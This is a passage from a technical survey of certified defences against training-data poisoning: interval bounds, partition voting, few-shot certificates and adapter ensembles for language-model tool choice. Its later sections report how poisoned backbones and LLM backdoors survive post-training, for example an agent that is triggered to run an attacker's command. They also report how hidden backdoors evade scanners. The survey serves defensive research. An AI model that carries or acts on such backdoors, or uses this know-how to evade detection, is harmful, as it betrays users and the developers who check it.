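| After step | Weight without poisoning | Range an attacker can reach | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.775 | 0.575 to 0.82 |
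| 6 | 0.98 | 0.86 to 1.08 | 0.05 to 1.89 |

Real training partly corrects itself, because a weight that the attacker has pushed too low gets a stronger pull upward. The calculation treats the weight and its gradient as independent, so it loses this correction and the error compounds.

A neural network adds further sources of error. The method chooses the worst poisoned examples separately for each weight, although one attack can't be the worst for all weights at once. The bounds also tend to loosen exponentially with the number of layers. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often had to train with larger batches or for fewer passes over the data than usual. Their results were weaker on tasks with many classes than on tasks with two classes or a single numeric output, which is discouraging for a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens.

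### The largest models certified with intervals

Sosnin and colleagues tested small networks, and in their two most realistic experiments they certified only the fine-tuning of the last layers. One used a classifier for retinal scans with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units. They pretrained it without images of drusen, deposits under the retina, then added those images and fine-tuned only the dense layer. Each batch had 6,000 images, half showing drusen. When an attacker could change about 600 labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

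The other model, PilotNet, predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. It has convolutional layers with 24 to 64 filters, followed by dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. The team fine-tuned the dense layers on a video with difficult lighting and bounded the error an attacker could cause by slightly altering the recorded steering angles. The certificates for both models assume that the pretrained layers are sound.

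The method can also train a whole network, but only on simpler tasks. In one test, a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units predicted household electricity use. Another test used MNIST images compressed to 32 numbers each and assumed an attacker who could change labels. On that test, Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models gave higher certified accuracy than this method at every attack size.

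These results define the attack budget as the number of poisoned examples per batch, not per dataset. To cover 250 poisoned documents that might all appear in the same batch, a developer has to allow for 250 in every batch. The calculated bounds therefore widen at every training step, even if most batches contain no poison.

Running time is less of a problem. The simplest version takes at most about four times as much computation as ordinary training, and Sosnin and colleagues usually measured less than twice the time. Their tighter bounds take more computation, by a factor that grows with the number and width of the layers. For a network with VaultGemma's 26 layers and width of 1,152, that factor would be on the order of 30,000.

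A later paper by Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), *Abstract Gradient Training*, replaces some of the intervals with mixed-integer programming, an optimization method that can track how quantities depend on each other. This gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. The paper also suggests combining the method with partitioning. If the bounds proved that every base model could withstand one poisoned example in its shard, the certified radius would roughly double, but the base models would have to be small enough for the bounds to work.

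### Noise in the data and feedback from users

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the training data instead of the gradients. The 2026 work on the primal-dual perspective combines both kinds of noise and adds a third, on the test input, to cover an attacker who both poisons the data and plants a trigger. In one MNIST experiment, the guarantee covered changes to the test image of up to 0.2 in Euclidean distance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is enough to change a single pixel by a fifth of its range. A visible sticker changes the image much more. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to text, because a trigger word is not a small change in any comparable sense.

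All of these certificates start from a fixed training set, but some developers keep updating a model with user feedback. An attacker can then watch the model change and adapt the next poisoned response. Ghitu and Wicker cite 2025 work by Bose and colleagues that addresses poisoning in this kind of online learning, with applications to human feedback, but note that it does not certify generated text.

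The interval method can handle part of this problem, since its bounds allow the attacker to choose new poison at every step after seeing the current weights. But it assumes that the honest examples stay the same, and with online feedback they change because people rate answers written by the current model. One poisoned rating can change the model slightly, which changes the answers that honest users see and the ratings they give. Voting has a similar problem if users rate the ensemble's answers, because every base model can then affect the data in every shard through those answers. A developer can restore the conditions of both proofs by collecting ratings on a fixed set of answers, but those ratings won't cover mistakes that only the updated model makes.

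## Certified fine-tuning on a frozen pretrained model

When the pretrained backbone is frozen, there is much less left to learn from the fine-tuning data. With good features, a linear probe trained on 50 labeled CIFAR-10 images can be more accurate than a small network trained from scratch on 1,000. The developer can therefore split the same dataset into far more shards before the base models become too inaccurate.

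### Certifying labels on learned features

This idea predates most foundation models. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who can change training labels but not the inputs. Since the inputs are safe, the developer can learn features from them without labels, then train only a linear classifier on those features.

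Their certificate comes from randomized smoothing. In principle, the developer flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier on the noisy labels, repeats this many times and takes a vote. With two classes, let p be the winner's share of the vote. The answer withstands r changed labels if

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) × ln(q/(1 − q))].

If the winner gets 99 percent of the vote, the formula covers no changed labels at q = 0.1, 19 at q = 0.4, and 80 at q = 0.45. A large certificate therefore requires classifiers that still agree when nearly half of their labels are wrong.

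Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a bound on p directly, without training these noisy classifiers. They can do this because the output of a least-squares linear classifier is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. The certificate is therefore deterministic, and they can establish values of p much closer to 1 than they could by sampling a few thousand classifiers. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the features, so poor features can make the certificates smaller but not false. On a two-class task with photographs of dogs and fish, the method had a certified accuracy of 81.3 percent against an attacker who could push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1 percent.

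Levine and Feizi replaced the smoothing with a partition vote. Their variant for changed labels, SS-DPA, sorts the photographs by pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assigns them to the k shards in turn, so a changed label affects only one shard. Assigning them in order is sound only because this attacker can't insert photographs. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they learned the features with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to two distorted copies of the same photograph.

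At least half of the test images withstood 645 changed labels on MNIST and 392 on CIFAR-10, compared with under 200 and 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' method. The table compares base models on shared features with base models trained from scratch on equally small shards.

| Dataset | Shards (k) | Labels per shard | One model, from scratch | One model, shared features | Vote, shared features | Median label changes covered |
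|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 98 | not tested | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of shards from 50 to 1,000 lowers the vote's accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with about 26 points when the base models are trained from scratch. On traffic signs, about two labeled photographs of each sign are enough for 83.6 percent accuracy. The pretrained features help least on MNIST, which was already easy to learn from few examples.

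### From labels to whole examples

SS-DPA learns its features from the same photographs that an attacker might alter, so its certificate covers only changes to labels. If the backbone is frozen and was pretrained on other data, changes to the fine-tuning data can't affect the features. The developer can then hash whole examples again, and the usual margin formula covers inserted and removed examples as well as changed labels.

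Each step after the backbone must still use data from only one shard. Rescaling the features by their average over the whole fine-tuning set would let one example influence every probe. Levine and Feizi found and corrected a similar flaw in training code they had adopted, which normalized each subset with constants from the entire training set.

The amount of data required becomes realistic for many organizations. Certifying a prediction against 100 inserted fine-tuning examples takes at least 201 shards. If 50 labeled examples per shard are enough, as they were on CIFAR-10, the developer needs about 10,000 labeled examples. With 1,000 per shard, the total would be 201,000.

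### The cost of probes and adapters

Linear probes share one pass through the backbone, so adding more of them takes almost no extra computation. For a 1,000-token prompt and 150 possible classes, one pass through a backbone with 1 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹² operations. Running 500 probes on 2,048 features adds about 3 × 10⁸ operations, or 0.015 percent. An ensemble of 500 adapters takes about 500 passes, or fewer if the adapters are only in the last layers.

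Probes lose this advantage when they are used to generate text. A probe that picks from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs about 102 million weights, and running 500 of them takes roughly 50 times as much computation per token as running the backbone. Probes are therefore best suited to tasks with a short list of possible answers.

A language model with an adapter also keeps its ability to read the prompt, so it can choose an option that never appeared in its shard, for example because the prompt describes it. An ordinary probe learns about each option only from labeled examples, so it has no basis for choosing one that its shard lacks. With 150 options and 100 examples per shard, every probe would have no examples of at least 50 options.

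### Five hundred adapters that choose a tool

For their tool-calling experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 software tools into 500 shards of 100. They trained a LoRA adapter on each shard for OLMo-2-1B, an open language model that already follows instructions. Accuracy is the share of requests for which the ensemble calls the correct tool.

| Training | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Time per request on one GPU |
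|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | unlimited | 0.3 seconds |
| Adapters in the last 3 layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |
| Adapters in all 16 layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |

The radius for the untrained model is unlimited because that model doesn't use the fine-tuning data at all.

A radius of 249 is only 0.5 percent of the training set, but it is well above the 50 to 100 examples that were enough in the fine-tuning attacks on single models. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, so the radius covers 124 edits, which is still above that range. The comparison is rough because those attacks targeted free text instead of tool choice, but few other certificates for language models reach the size of a demonstrated attack.

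The median of 249 is just below the ceiling of 250, so on half of the requests nearly all 500 adapters chose the same tool. The certificate rules out calls to every other valid tool, so here it amounts to the ordinary vote margin.

The median radius covers wrong answers as well as correct ones, and Ghitu and Wicker don't report certified accuracy. At least half of the requests have a radius of 249 or more, and 67 percent of the answers are correct, so at least 17 percent of requests meet both conditions. Certified accuracy at that radius is therefore between 17 and 67 percent, and probably nearer the top of this range, since models usually agree more on questions they answer correctly.

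The adapters may also agree partly because training on 100 examples each did not move them far from their common starting point. But adapters on just the last three layers change less of the model and agree less with each other, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The full adapters may have learned the task well enough to arrive at the same answers.

The experiment also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by splitting the training data, because Ghitu and Wicker compare the ensemble with the untrained model but don't report results for a single adapter trained on all 50,000 examples. The loss would be almost nothing if such an adapter reached 70 percent, but 28 points if it reached 95 percent. The small losses on CIFAR-10 are encouraging, but sorting photographs into ten classes is a much easier task for a probe than choosing among 150 tools is for a model.

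### Trimmed distances for a handful of examples

Partition voting needs enough examples to fill many shards. But in few-shot classification, a user has only a few labeled examples of each class, perhaps 50 photographs in total, and relies on the backbone for the rest. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) provides a certificate for this setting that requires neither shards nor training.

Few-shot classifiers are easy to attack even when the backbone is clean. An attacker who knows the backbone can slightly alter a photograph of a cat so that its features nearly match those of one particular dog. The photograph still looks like a cat and has the correct label, so a person checking the data sees nothing wrong. One such example can shift a linear probe's boundary enough that it classifies that dog as a cat.

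FCert measures the distance between the features of a new input and those of each of the K labeled examples in a class. It discards the K′ smallest and K′ largest distances and averages the rest. With the distances sorted from d₁ to d_K, the class's score is

R = (d_{K′+1} + … + d_{K−K′}) / (K − 2K′),

and the class with the lowest score wins. Suppose an attacker replaces T examples of one class, where T is at most K′. To raise R as far as possible, the attacker turns the T smallest distances into the largest. The average then runs from d_{K′+1+T} to d_{K−K′+T}. To lower R, the attacker does the reverse. The certificate holds if the winner's highest possible score is below every rival's lowest possible score, however the attacker divides the T replacements between the two classes.

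A photograph of a husky might have distances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to five labeled huskies, and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 to five labeled malamutes. With K′ = 2, only the middle distance in each class counts, and "husky" wins because 4 is smaller than 8. Replacing two huskies can raise the husky score to 6, replacing two malamutes can lower the malamute score to 6, and replacing one of each can change the scores to 5 and 7. "Husky" still wins each time, so the answer withstands any two replacements. An attacker who replaces three of the five examples in one class controls its middle distance, so the guarantee does not cover three replacements.

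The largest T that FCert can certify is therefore just under half the number of examples per class. Wang, Zou and Jia also prove that their calculation can't be improved without further assumptions, because some set of T + 1 replacements always changes the answer or produces a tie. They count a replacement as one change, so T = 2 corresponds to a radius of 4 under symmetric difference. They assume that the user fixes the number of examples per class, which prevents an attacker from flooding a class with new ones.

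The FCert paper tested the method on image features from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images without captions. For text, it used embedding services from Google and OpenAI that return a list of numbers for each passage. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as uncertified few-shot methods. It had higher certified accuracy than partition voting, bagging and nearest neighbors, probably because a vote records only which class was closest, while FCert also uses how close it was. With an online service, the proof also requires the provider to return the same numbers for the same text each time.

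These experiments include partition voting on CLIP and DINOv2 features, but with very few shards and class averages instead of linear probes. Wang, Zou and Jia used as many shards as there were examples per class, which was 5, 10 or 15. Voting added little computation. On bird photographs with CLIP features, a prediction took 0.41 milliseconds with partition voting, 0.36 with FCert and 0.34 with an ordinary classifier based on class averages.

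### Adding the names of the classes

CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it can also turn a phrase such as "a photo of a husky" into features and compare them with those of an image. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, combined this comparison with FCert's trimmed distances in a method called LeFCert. The score of a class is

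R = (sum of the trimmed distances from the input to the examples) + λ × q × (distance from the input to the class name),

where q is the trimmed average distance between the examples and the class name, and λ sets the overall weight of the text. An attacker who alters examples can change the sum and q, but not the distance from the input to the class name. Both trimmed quantities have bounds like those in FCert, so the certificate follows in the same way, and with λ = 0 the method is FCert. (Lai and colleagues want the class name to count more when the examples lie close to it. In this formula, its weight instead grows as they move away. The proof holds either way.)

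The table gives certified accuracy for tasks with five classes and ten examples per class, all using CLIP features. T is again the number of replaced examples.

| Dataset | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (everyday objects) | Partition vote | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet (varied objects) | Partition vote | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
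| | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | Partition vote | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so a two-point difference is a single image. Lai and colleagues ran a larger test with 500 images per dataset, but used only one set of labeled examples for each. In this test, LeFCert certified 90 percent of the CIFAR-FS images at T = 4, and FCert certified 37 percent. A collective certificate, in which the attacker has to use the same budget against all 500 images, raised LeFCert's figure to 94 percent.

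With ten examples per class, the trimming can withstand at most four replacements. DPA also covered four replaced photographs at the median on CIFAR-10, but its base models learned from 50,000 training photographs in total, while the user here supplies only 50. However, distinguishing five classes is easier than distinguishing ten.

Lai and colleagues don't compare LeFCert with a baseline in which CLIP classifies images from the class names alone, with no labeled examples. Poisoned examples can't affect that classifier, so its certified accuracy is the same at every T, including T = 5, where LeFCert's drops to zero. Without this baseline, it is hard to know how much of LeFCert's 92 or 96 percent at T = 3 depends on the labeled examples. The tool-calling experiment has the same kind of baseline, an untrained model with 40 percent accuracy regardless of the number of poisoned examples. A fine-tuning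 certificate is useful only if the certified accuracy is higher than the frozen model's accuracy without fine-tuning data.

A further variant goes beyond four examples by assuming the attacker can change each image only slightly. It makes 1,000 noisy copies of each image, removes some of the noise with a diffusion model, and averages the features the backbone computes from them, so a small change to the image can change the features only slightly. On Tiered-ImageNet, this certified 62 percent of test images at T = 5 and 28 percent at T = 9. But the guarantee holds only if each poisoned photograph changes by at most 0.1 in Euclidean distance, which is a tenth of a single pixel's brightness range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't cover an attacker who swaps one photograph for another. The 50 test images also took about an hour to process, compared with 5.5 seconds for the basic method.

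### Tasks for which frozen features are too weak

A probe can only distinguish classes that the frozen features already separate. On CIFAR-10, increasing the labels per shard from 200 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of votes among SS-DPA's probes only from 90.3 to 90.9 percent, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the features. Because the probes share those features, they make many of the same errors, and voting can't correct those.

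Lai and colleagues' results on citation networks show how much certificates depend on the backbone. They used GraphCLIP, a counterpart of CLIP for networks, to sort scientific papers by topic. With ten examples per class, LeFCert correctly classified 79 percent of papers in one network and 65 percent in another. At T = 3, its certified accuracy was 45 and 49 percent respectively, about half of what it achieved on images of everyday objects.

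When the features are too weak, the developer can train more of the model, as in the tool-calling experiment with adapters in all 16 layers. This slows down each request and can require more examples. Wang, Zou and Jia found that fine-tuning the whole backbone on a few labeled images sometimes lowered accuracy, because the model overfitted to them. A task that differs greatly from the pretraining data may therefore need larger shards, and so fewer of them.

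### A clean backbone

All of these certificates depend on a clean backbone. Wang, Zou and Jia explicitly assume that a trusted provider trained the model and that nobody has tampered with its weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues, and Levine and Feizi, make the equivalent assumption that the photographs used to learn the features are clean. Attackers can violate this assumption by poisoning little data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports successful targeted attacks on CLIP with 0.005 percent of the pretraining data poisoned.

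Suppose a poisoned backbone maps a stop sign with a sticker on it to the features of a speed limit sign. Every probe trained on correctly labeled photographs will then classify it as a speed limit sign. The vote is unanimous, so the wrong answer gets the largest certified radius the ensemble can provide.

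## When the pretrained model is itself poisoned

A fine-tuning certificate compares the developer's fine-tuning data with altered versions of it and assumes the backbone stays the same. Poisoning the pretraining data can change the backbone, which affects all k base models at once.

### Why the radius for pretraining data is zero

Write P for the pretraining data, B(P) for the backbone it produces, and D₁, …, D_k for the shards of the fine-tuning data D. Base model s casts the vote

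v_s = h(B(P), D_s, x),

where h stands for training an adapter or probe and applying it to the input x. If F(P, D, x) is the winner of the vote, the certificate guarantees that

F(P, D′, x) = F(P, D, x) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r.

P is the same on both sides. Ghitu and Wicker, for example, define D as a set of prompts, each with a label or a preference, so D doesn't include web pages from the pretraining corpus.

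The vote-margin proof relies on each changed fine-tuning example affecting only one vote. Changing one pretraining document leaves every shard intact but may change the pretrained model B(P), which all k votes depend on. Changing k votes can reduce the winner's lead by 2k, and the lead is at most k, so the certified radius with respect to P is zero, however large r is. For example, a unanimous vote of 500 adapters is certified against 250 inserted fine-tuning examples but not against even one inserted web page.

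More careful counting can't raise the guarantee above zero unless the developer also proves something about pretraining. A contrived pretraining program could return a backdoored backbone whenever one particular sentence appears in P, so a single document could change every vote. Real pretraining is less fragile, so a real backbone probably tolerates some poison, but voting gives no proof of how much.

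Differentially private pretraining does provide such a proof, but VaultGemma's guarantee covers only about ten training sequences.

### Image encoders poisoned with a few examples

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested how easily an attacker can poison a backbone like CLIP. They trained models of this type on 3 million captioned images from the web, with a few misleading image-caption pairs mixed in. With three poisoned pairs, the model assigned one chosen image to a chosen class, out of 1,000, in 40 percent of attempts. With 15 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 15 million images, the attack succeeded 20 percent of the time.

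A backdoor that works on any image carrying a small patch required more poisoned images. With 300 of them, or 0.01 percent of the smaller dataset, the attack succeeded about half the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

These success rates are for classifying images by comparing them with class names. Carlini and Terzis also trained linear probes on 50,000 clean, correctly labeled images. In the attack on a single image, the probe was vulnerable whenever the comparison with class names was. With the patch, the backdoor sometimes worked on the comparison but failed on the probe, for reasons they leave open. A clean probe may therefore block some backdoors, but developers can't count on it. LeFCert, the few-shot method, relies partly on comparing images with class names, the more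 vulnerable of the two approaches.

A vote among probes offers little protection because all the probes share the same distorted features. Ordinary pairs of images typically scored 0.1 for similarity, but pairs with the patch scored 0.78, on a scale where 1 means that the two images' features point in the same direction. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes this as a change in the geometry of the features, not just in a decision boundary.

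An attacker doesn't need captions either. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) attacked encoders that learn from images alone. The attack poisoned up to 1 percent of the pretraining images (500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs). The study then trained classifiers on clean data for three other tasks and checked whether each one misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended.

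| Task | Success, encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | Success, encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 80% | 70% |
| Whether a person wears a face mask | 90% | 100% |
| Land use in satellite images | 50% | 40% |

Each figure is an average over only ten trials. One encoder could also carry attacks on all three tasks with about the same success if the attacker supplied the full amount of poison for each one. Accuracy on other images usually changed by less than one percentage point.

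### Language model backdoors that survive post-training

Language models usually go through more training between pretraining and release, which could erase a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data. Three of the four attacks they tested had a measurable effect on the finished models.

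| Attack | Trigger needed? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift toward the attacker's choice |

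Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison for the gibberish attack. The backdoor survived even when they poisoned only 0.001 percent of the tokens, or 1 million tokens. That is roughly two and a half times as much text as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment.

The attack's failure on harmful requests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The trigger still changed the models' behavior, and many of the resulting answers were incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5 percent of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn to answer such requests coherently. The attack may therefore have failed because post-training removed the backdoor or because the models never learned it properly.

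Hu and colleagues used a backdoor to make an agent run an attacker's command, and the backdoor survived a longer pipeline that ended with reinforcement learning. They also poisoned 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, and compared three model sizes and two kinds of trigger. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Trigger: a kind of file path in the user's own request | Trigger: a rare string planted in text the agent reads |
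|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models trained on the same number of tokens with the same share of poison, but the larger ones seem to have retained more of what they learned from it. Hu and colleagues found no sign of the trend leveling off, though 4 billion parameters is small by current standards. Many developers also train models on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the effect of this stage on the backdoor is unknown.

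The base model rarely issued the command because it had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor then worked more often. A company that ran the same test on the base model before building on it could therefore have concluded that the model was safe.

Tests on ordinary requests would have done little to reveal the backdoor either. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. If a user divides clean fine-tuning data among 500 adapters, each adapter gets far less training than these models received after pretraining, so there is little reason to expect the adapters to remove such a backdoor.

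### A backdoor that fine-tuning activates

An attacker who publishes a pretrained model can change its weights directly. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in image encoders and then trained the encoders further to suppress it. The released encoder behaves normally even when the trigger is present, but the backdoor returns when a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. A certified radius measured in training examples doesn't cover this attack, because the attacker isn't limited to changing data.

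In one experiment, an encoder classified satellite images into 45 types of scene. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen class for 0.01 percent of images before the user's fine-tuning and 87 percent afterward. The attack also worked on CLIP and DINOv2, the two families of image encoders used in the few-shot certificate experiments. When the user's satellite images came from a different dataset than the attacker's, the trigger changed the answer to the chosen class for 49 percent of images from other classes with CLIP and 40 percent with DINOv2.

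Most of these experiments fine-tuned the whole encoder. In a single run with a LoRA adapter, which updated only 2.5 percent of the weights, the trigger still worked for 55 percent of images. Jin and colleagues did not test a linear probe on a frozen encoder, but they cite an older attack designed for that situation, which hides the backdoor in layers that users are expected to freeze. Its success rate falls from 99 percent to zero when a user fine-tunes every layer. Freezing the backbone makes certified fine-tuning computationally practical, but it preserves this kind of backdoor.

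The new attack is also limited because the attacker has to anticipate the user's task and collect similar images. A backdoor built for photographs of house numbers worked on 45 percent of such images but on almost none when the user fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits. The attack is therefore more dangerous for common, predictable tasks than for unusual ones.

### Curated or older pretraining data

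Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text, and screen for poison. These measures reduce the number of people who can attack the backbone, but a reputable source can still contain poison. Zhang and colleagues use an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3 percent of one pretraining dataset, so the attacker could control up to 0.27 percent of that dataset, more than the 0.1 percent in their main experiments.

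If a small number of documents is enough for an attack, screening has to catch nearly all of the poison. Zhang and colleagues expect filters to catch some gibberish and toxic text, but think fluent text that promotes a product or a false fact will probably pass. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was also ordinary prose, with no conversation format for a filter to detect.

Older data offers another kind of protection. If somebody stored a copy of a dataset and published its cryptographic hash in 2018, an attacker can't insert anything today without changing the hash. The developer has to use the stored text rather than download it again from a list of old web addresses. The copy may still contain poison from before 2018, and a backbone trained on it will lack information about later events.

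If a developer could prove that no attacker had access to any of the pretraining data, the backbone would be clean and the fine-tuning certificate would need no further assumption. Hashes and trusted suppliers provide evidence about who could change the data, but they don't prove that nobody did. Using curated or older data therefore lowers the risk without giving a positive certified radius for pretraining.

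Even if the training data is clean, someone could have altered the model's weights. Reproducible training can help detect this. If a developer publishes the data, code and checkpoints, and another organization can repeat the training steps with identical results, a backdoor added to the weights after training would make them differ from the reproduced ones. Donaghy and colleagues made their 1.6-billion-parameter model reproducible in this way.

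### Scanning for backdoors

Scanners search a finished model for signs of a hidden trigger. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for words that make a language model produce nearly the same features for unrelated texts. Adding a candidate word to a clean model's input barely changed the features, with an average similarity of 0.97 between those before and after, while adding the trigger to a backdoored model's input reduced the similarity to 0.08. The scanner found at least 98.3 percent of the backdoors across 15 models and nine tasks.

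Zhao and colleagues search for the trigger itself because fine-tuning changes the features. A scanner that relies on a backdoor's features in the original model may not detect it in the fine-tuned one, but the word that activates the backdoor stays the same. However, their search for triggers made of several tokens uses a list of 7,000 words and assumes that triggered texts cluster together, so it could miss a backdoor whose trigger uses other words or whose triggered texts don't cluster.

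Jin and colleagues' results show how much a scanner's performance depends on the attack. Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, flagged none of five encoders with the hidden backdoor. After fine-tuning, it flagged one of five but named the wrong class. Another scanner, DECREE, flagged none. CLIP-Inspector, which works only on CLIP models, flagged all five poisoned CLIP models, and its repair reduced the attack's success rate to 2 percent while keeping accuracy at 95 percent.

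A scanner would have to rule out every possible trigger to restore a proof. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences, and a trigger can also be a broad pattern, such as a type of file path. A scanner with a high detection rate is worth running on a backbone before using it, but that rate measures performance on known attacks and doesn't provide a certified radius.

### Further training on clean data

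Continued training can weaken a backdoor. Liu and colleagues trained their poisoned encoders further on clean images, which reduced the attack's success without lowering accuracy. This took another 300 passes over the clean images, as many as the original pretraining had made over its data. They warn that the defense requires a large clean dataset. A developer with enough clean data could instead use it to pretrain a new encoder.

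Training on clean data can also bring a backdoor back. Jin and colleagues removed seemingly inactive parts of a fine-tuned encoder, which reduced the attack's success rate from 87 to 20 percent but lowered accuracy from 93 to 62 percent. Further training on clean data restored accuracy but raised the attack's success rate to 48 percent. Another repair method reduced the success rate to below 4 percent, but later fine-tuning on clean data raised it to as much as 47 percent.

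A proof that continued training removes the poisoning would have to show that the final model doesn't depend on its starting weights. This is possible for a linear probe with a suitable loss function, because there is only one best set of weights and training to completion finds it from any starting point. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the probe still depends on the poisoned backbone's features. Continued training therefore lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the developer should test the model again after every round.

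### Spreading the adapters over several backbones

Using several independent backbones can restore a proof, because one poisoned backbone then affects only some of the votes. Suppose a developer trains 500 adapters, each on its own shard, and attaches 100 to each of five backbones. The shard's number determines its backbone, so an attacker can't influence the assignment through the fine-tuning data.

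One of the five backbones is poisoned. When a user's request contains the trigger, all 100 of its adapters vote to delete a file instead of reading it. On each of the four clean backbones, 90 adapters vote to read the file, two vote to delete it, and eight vote for other tools. In total, "read" gets 360 votes and "delete" gets 108, so the agent reads the file. If all 500 adapters had used the poisoned backbone and behaved the same way, "delete" would have won unanimously, with a certified radius of 250.

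The developer doesn't know which backbone is poisoned, but can still calculate a certificate. Write G for the number of backbones and b for the number that may be poisoned. The poisoned backbones can change up to bk/G votes, and r altered fine-tuning examples can change r more. The answer stays the same if

2 × (bk/G + r) ≤ n₁ − n₂ − t,

where n₁ − n₂ is the winner's lead and t accounts for ties, as before. The lead here is 252. With b = 1 and t = 0, the formula gives r = 26. The proof covers replacing any one backbone with any other, including replacing the poisoned one with a clean version, and changing up to 26 fine-tuning examples at the same time.

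The developer can improve this slightly by using the actual votes in each group. Switching a clean group entirely to "delete" would narrow the lead by 188 votes, not 200, because ten of its adapters didn't vote for "read" and two already voted for "delete". No other group could narrow it more. That leaves a lead of 64, which raises r to 32.

With 500 votes across five backbones, even a unanimous result tolerates only 250 changed fine-tuning examples if no backbone is poisoned, 150 if one is, and 50 if two are. If three are poisoned, the attacker controls 300 votes and can choose the answer.

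The proof counts the number of poisoned backbones, however much poison each one contains. But a single poisoned web page can reach all five if their developers used the same crawl, so backbones from different companies are not necessarily independent. FineWeb and Dolma, the datasets behind Hu and colleagues' and Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both include pages from Common Crawl. The same problem arises if one backbone was trained on another's output, or if all five started from the same weights, as experts branched from one seed model do.

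A developer who trains the backbones could enforce independence by dividing the pretraining corpus among them. Splitting 15 trillion tokens into five parts, with models shrunk to match, would raise each backbone's predicted loss only from 1.88 to 1.94 under the corrected Chinchilla formula, although both figures lie outside the range of the original experiments. But the proof would cover at most two poisoned documents, because three could land in three different parts and affect a majority of the backbones. Covering 250 documents would again take at least 501 backbones, each trained on its own part.

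Liu and colleagues tested a small version of this idea using bagging. They pretrained 100 encoders, each on 500 randomly chosen images, trained a classifier on each encoder, and let the classifiers vote. The attack's success rate fell to zero, but accuracy on everyday objects fell from about 71 to 43 percent with CIFAR-10 and from 64 to 42 percent with Tiny-ImageNet. The proof can't explain the drop in attack success, because even with a unanimous vote, Jia and colleagues' formula covers at most 69 modified images in CIFAR-10, and the attack used 500. About 99 percent of the random samples would have contained at least one modified image.

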